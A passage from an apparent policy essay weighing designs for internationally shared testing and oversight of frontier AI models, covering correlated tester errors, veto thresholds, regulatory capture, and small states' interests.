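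A third benefit is that fewer people would handle models without safeguards. Even if testers connect securely and the model's weights never leave the company, each institute needs accounts that a thief could use. One shared laboratory would need fewer accounts, though it would be a bigger target. Opening access to one model at a time, and closing it afterwards, would limit the damage from a stolen account.

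Small states have the most to gain. If Moldova demanded a test, a frontier developer could leave the Moldovan market and lose little revenue. As a member of a shared body, Moldova could ask for tests in Romanian and read the results for models that its hospitals use. But membership doesn't guarantee influence. In Altman's forum, countries would receive the technology if they followed the rules, so a small state that disagreed with a rule might lose access. A treaty could protect small members by giving each one, however few votes it had, the right to request a test, see the full report and publish a dissent.

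### How much a second tester adds

A shared tester that misses a danger misses it for everyone. Separate testers offer some protection, and simple probability shows how much.

Suppose that a model has a dangerous ability and that each tester has a probability *q* of missing it. Let *q* be 0.3, or 30%. If two testers' mistakes are unrelated, the probability that both miss it is *q*², or 9%. In practice they may use the same question sets and read the same research, so they will tend to miss the same things. The correlation *r* measures this tendency: it is 0 if their mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they always make the same ones. The probability that both miss the danger is then:

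*q*² + *r* × *q*(1 − *q*)

With *r* at 0.5, the risk is 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.21 = 0.195, or 19.5%. The second tester cuts the risk by 21 percentage points if its mistakes are unrelated to the first tester's, by 10.5 points at a correlation of 0.5, and not at all if the two always err together.

The formula also shows when two teams should merge. Two separate teams with a correlation of 0.5 together miss 19.5% of dangers. A merged team is safer only if it misses less than that, so it would have to eliminate more than a third of the mistakes that one team makes alone. At a correlation of 0.8, the separate teams miss 25.8%, and the merged team would need to eliminate only about a seventh.

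Nobody appears to have measured how strongly AI institutes' mistakes are correlated. The correlation was evidently high among the aviation regulators that approved the Boeing 737 MAX, since they shared a rule that left out the same sensor. The gap between Singapore's and South Korea's scores doesn't prove that their mistakes are unrelated, because their software also differed.

Institutes can lower the correlation between their mistakes without testing everything twice. The second institute could use different tools, look for different dangers, and write down its own conclusions before reading the first one's report. Suppose the main tester misses 30% of dangers, a small check of this kind misses 60%, and their mistakes are unrelated. Together they miss 0.3 × 0.6, or 18%, which is slightly better than two full teams with a correlation of 0.5.

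### The cost of many vetoes

More testers also mean more false alarms. Suppose five independent testers each have a 5% chance of objecting to a safe model. The chance that none objects is 0.95 to the fifth power, or about 77%, so at least one would object to about 23% of safe models. If any one tester could block a release worldwide, all of those models would be held up.

The answer is to require more than one objection before a joint block. The table uses the same 30% chance of missing a danger and 5% chance of a false alarm, and assumes that the five testers' mistakes are unrelated.

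| Rule for stopping a release | Dangerous model gets through | Safe model stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One tester decides | 30% | 5% |
| Any one of five can stop it | 0.2% | 23% |
| At least two of five must object | 3% | 2% |

The two-objection rule does better than a single tester in both columns. Real testers' mistakes are partly related, so the advantage would be smaller than the table shows. If all five testers always made the same mistakes, every row would read 30% and 5%. The rule also risks overriding a lone objector that has found a real danger the others missed. To reduce that risk, a single objection could trigger a short delay and a second look, and two could stop the release.

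None of this requires a country to give up control of its own market. If five countries decide separately, a false alarm in one keeps the model out of that country only. The 23% comes from letting each country decide for all the others.

### Would companies capture a shared body?

Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, raised the best-known objection to the companies' plans. At Georgetown University in September 2026, he said AI companies were asking for "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Mondaq reports that he warned the campaign could look like "moat digging", with the leading companies using regulation to keep out smaller rivals.

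Ferguson said this was his personal opinion. He was attacking the combination of a request for new regulation with a request for an antitrust exemption that would let competitors discuss slowing down. Amodei had asked for a narrow waiver of this kind, although OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, thought the companies could talk about safety without one. Ferguson's warning applies to a standards body that the leading companies pay for, but not directly to governments that share test results, because they don't need such a waiver.

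Capture could happen gradually and without bribery. Hassabis proposes developing the first tests in consultation with the leading companies, which know the models best. Those companies would naturally suggest tests they already run. The body might then require procedures that suit a developer with hundreds of safety staff, and a newcomer would have to copy them even if it had found a cheaper method that worked as well. The body's employees might hesitate to object if they hoped to work for those companies later. Several national regulators can check each other, because a strict one can embarrass a lenient one, and a single body would lose that check.

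The companies already have plenty of access. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that corporate leaders took part in that summer's international meetings. Google DeepMind and Anthropic were also arguing for a greater industry role in safety standards, according to *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* (Borak, 2026). Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, complained that "a small group of commercially aligned companies" should not write the rules. Cohere competes with those companies, so Gomez also has a commercial interest.

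Both Hassabis and Anthropic would exempt small developers. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a company page with the same title as Amodei's essay, limits the rules to models trained with more than 10^25 operations by companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending. These limits protect start-ups but not a challenger that has just grown past them.

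Independent funding and public authority would help more. A government could collect a compulsory fee from developers and fix the body's budget for several years, so that no company could threaten to withdraw its contribution. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* adds that companies should advise on standards while the government sets and enforces them. It also observes that, over the previous two years, each of the three leading developers had retreated from its own safety commitments or worked around them.

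Government control is also risky, because a state may favour its national companies. For instance, an American-led body could inherit CAISI's task of shielding American firms from foreign regulation. Amodei wants any power to block models to include safeguards against political favouritism. Testers from a country without a leading developer could also review the body's findings.

### Weak standards and distant decisions

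An international agreement can also end up only as strict as its least willing member will accept. Suppose ten governments are negotiating the highest virology score they will allow in a public model without extra safeguards. Nine would accept 50%, but the tenth insists on 80%. If all ten have to agree, the tenth can block any lower limit. Mutual recognition can produce a similar result without negotiation, because developers who are free to choose their tester will go to the most lenient one.

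Governments can prevent most of this by treating the common standard as a minimum. The other nine could then keep their 50% limit, and the countries would assign testers to models so that developers couldn't choose their own. Anthropic and ARI both apply this principle within the United States, opposing federal rules that replace state laws unless the federal rules are strong. Developers would lose some of the simplicity they want, because limits would still differ. Even a weak minimum would be an improvement in the many countries with no rules for frontier models.

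The loss of democratic control is harder to repair. If an international body makes the decisions, Canadian voters who think it too lenient can't replace its leaders, and their parliament can't amend its rules alone. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all, and points out that Anthropic, whose chief executive is proposing the slowdown, is currently winning the race. The same question applies to a body dominated by unelected technical experts.

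A treaty could limit the body to reporting what it finds and leave the decision on each release to ministers who answer to a parliament. The treaty could also let members withdraw, and it could expire after five years unless they renewed it.

Most countries, though, have little control to lose. Companies decide in private when to release a model, and the US Commerce Department can cut off foreign users overnight with a letter. A Kenyan minister with a seat on a shared body would have more say than now. The United States, China and the EU would give up the most, because they currently have the most power over AI companies. This helps explain why the American administration is reluctant and why leaders of many smaller countries signed the Finnish-Norwegian appeal.

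### Four designs compared

The table compares four ways of sharing oversight on these grounds.

| Design | Protection against a missed danger | Risk of capture | Risk of a weak common standard | Who controls releases | Gain for small states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact office only | Unchanged | Low, as the office decides nothing | Low | Each country | Small: they receive the same documents |
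| Common data, separate decisions | Good if some tests differ | Moderate, through the choice of tests | Low if countries keep their own limits | Each country | Large: they can read results they couldn't produce |
| Rotating lead evaluator | Depends on whose turn it is | Moderate, but no company always faces the same tester | Moderate | Each country, if the lead only tests | Large for those able to take a turn |
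| International certification of jurisdictions | Depends on each country's regulator | Moderate, through the common standards | High if every member must agree | Each country, within a common minimum | A voice in setting standards, but also a duty to meet them |

**A contact office** avoids most of the dangers because it changes so little. It would pool no experts and find no new risks.

**Common data with separate decisions** means that several authorities still review the evidence, but they all review the same evidence. If two authorities run their own tests and their mistakes have a correlation of 0.2, both might miss a danger 13% of the time. If they switch to a single set of data and the correlation rises to 0.7, both would miss it 24% of the time. They could reverse much of that increase if each used part of the savings to run tests that the other doesn't. OpenAI's *Helping build shared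 standards for advanced AI* already supports work to make safety practices "interoperable across organizations, jurisdictions, and the supply chain", so developers would probably cooperate with a common format.

With a **rotating lead evaluator**, one institute would run the main test of a model for the others, and a different institute would lead on the next model. This spreads experience and makes it harder for a company to cultivate one friendly tester. But institutes differ in skill, and if three of them miss 20%, 30% and 50% of dangers, rotation would miss 33% on average, while always using the best would miss 20%. A developer that knew the schedule could also time its release for the weakest institute's turn. The countries could address both problems by letting institutes lead only in subjects where they have shown competence, and by choosing the lead at random from those that qualify.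 A second institute should still run a small, different test each time.

Under **jurisdictional certification**, an international body would examine governments instead of licensing companies or testing their models itself. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues (2023) proposed that states agree on minimum standards for overseeing AI, and that an International AI Organization certify each jurisdiction whose laws and enforcement met them. The proposal drew on existing bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which audits how well countries supervise aviation safety and leaves supervision of airlines to national authorities.

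Participating states could enforce the certificate through trade. They could ban imports of products whose supply chains use AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and refuse to export specialised chips to those jurisdictions. A country that wanted to sell AI abroad, or buy the hardware to build it, would therefore have a reason to regulate properly. Amodei's proposed coalition would also use chips as leverage, but it would start with democracies, whereas certification would depend on how well a country oversees AI.

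Certification would give two countries a better reason to rely on each other's testers, because outsiders would have checked how those testers work. It wouldn't automatically mean fewer tests for a developer, since each country could still insist on its own. The certifiers would need to return regularly and be able to withdraw a certificate. Otherwise, one mistaken approval could cover every developer in the country for years.

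The United States would be the hardest case. In late 2026 it had state laws but no binding federal rules for frontier models, so it might not have qualified. Other countries would then have had to ban products built on models their businesses relied on, or make an exception for the largest producer. Certification would initially put more pressure on countries that hoped to become AI exporters than on the United States, where most frontier developers already work.
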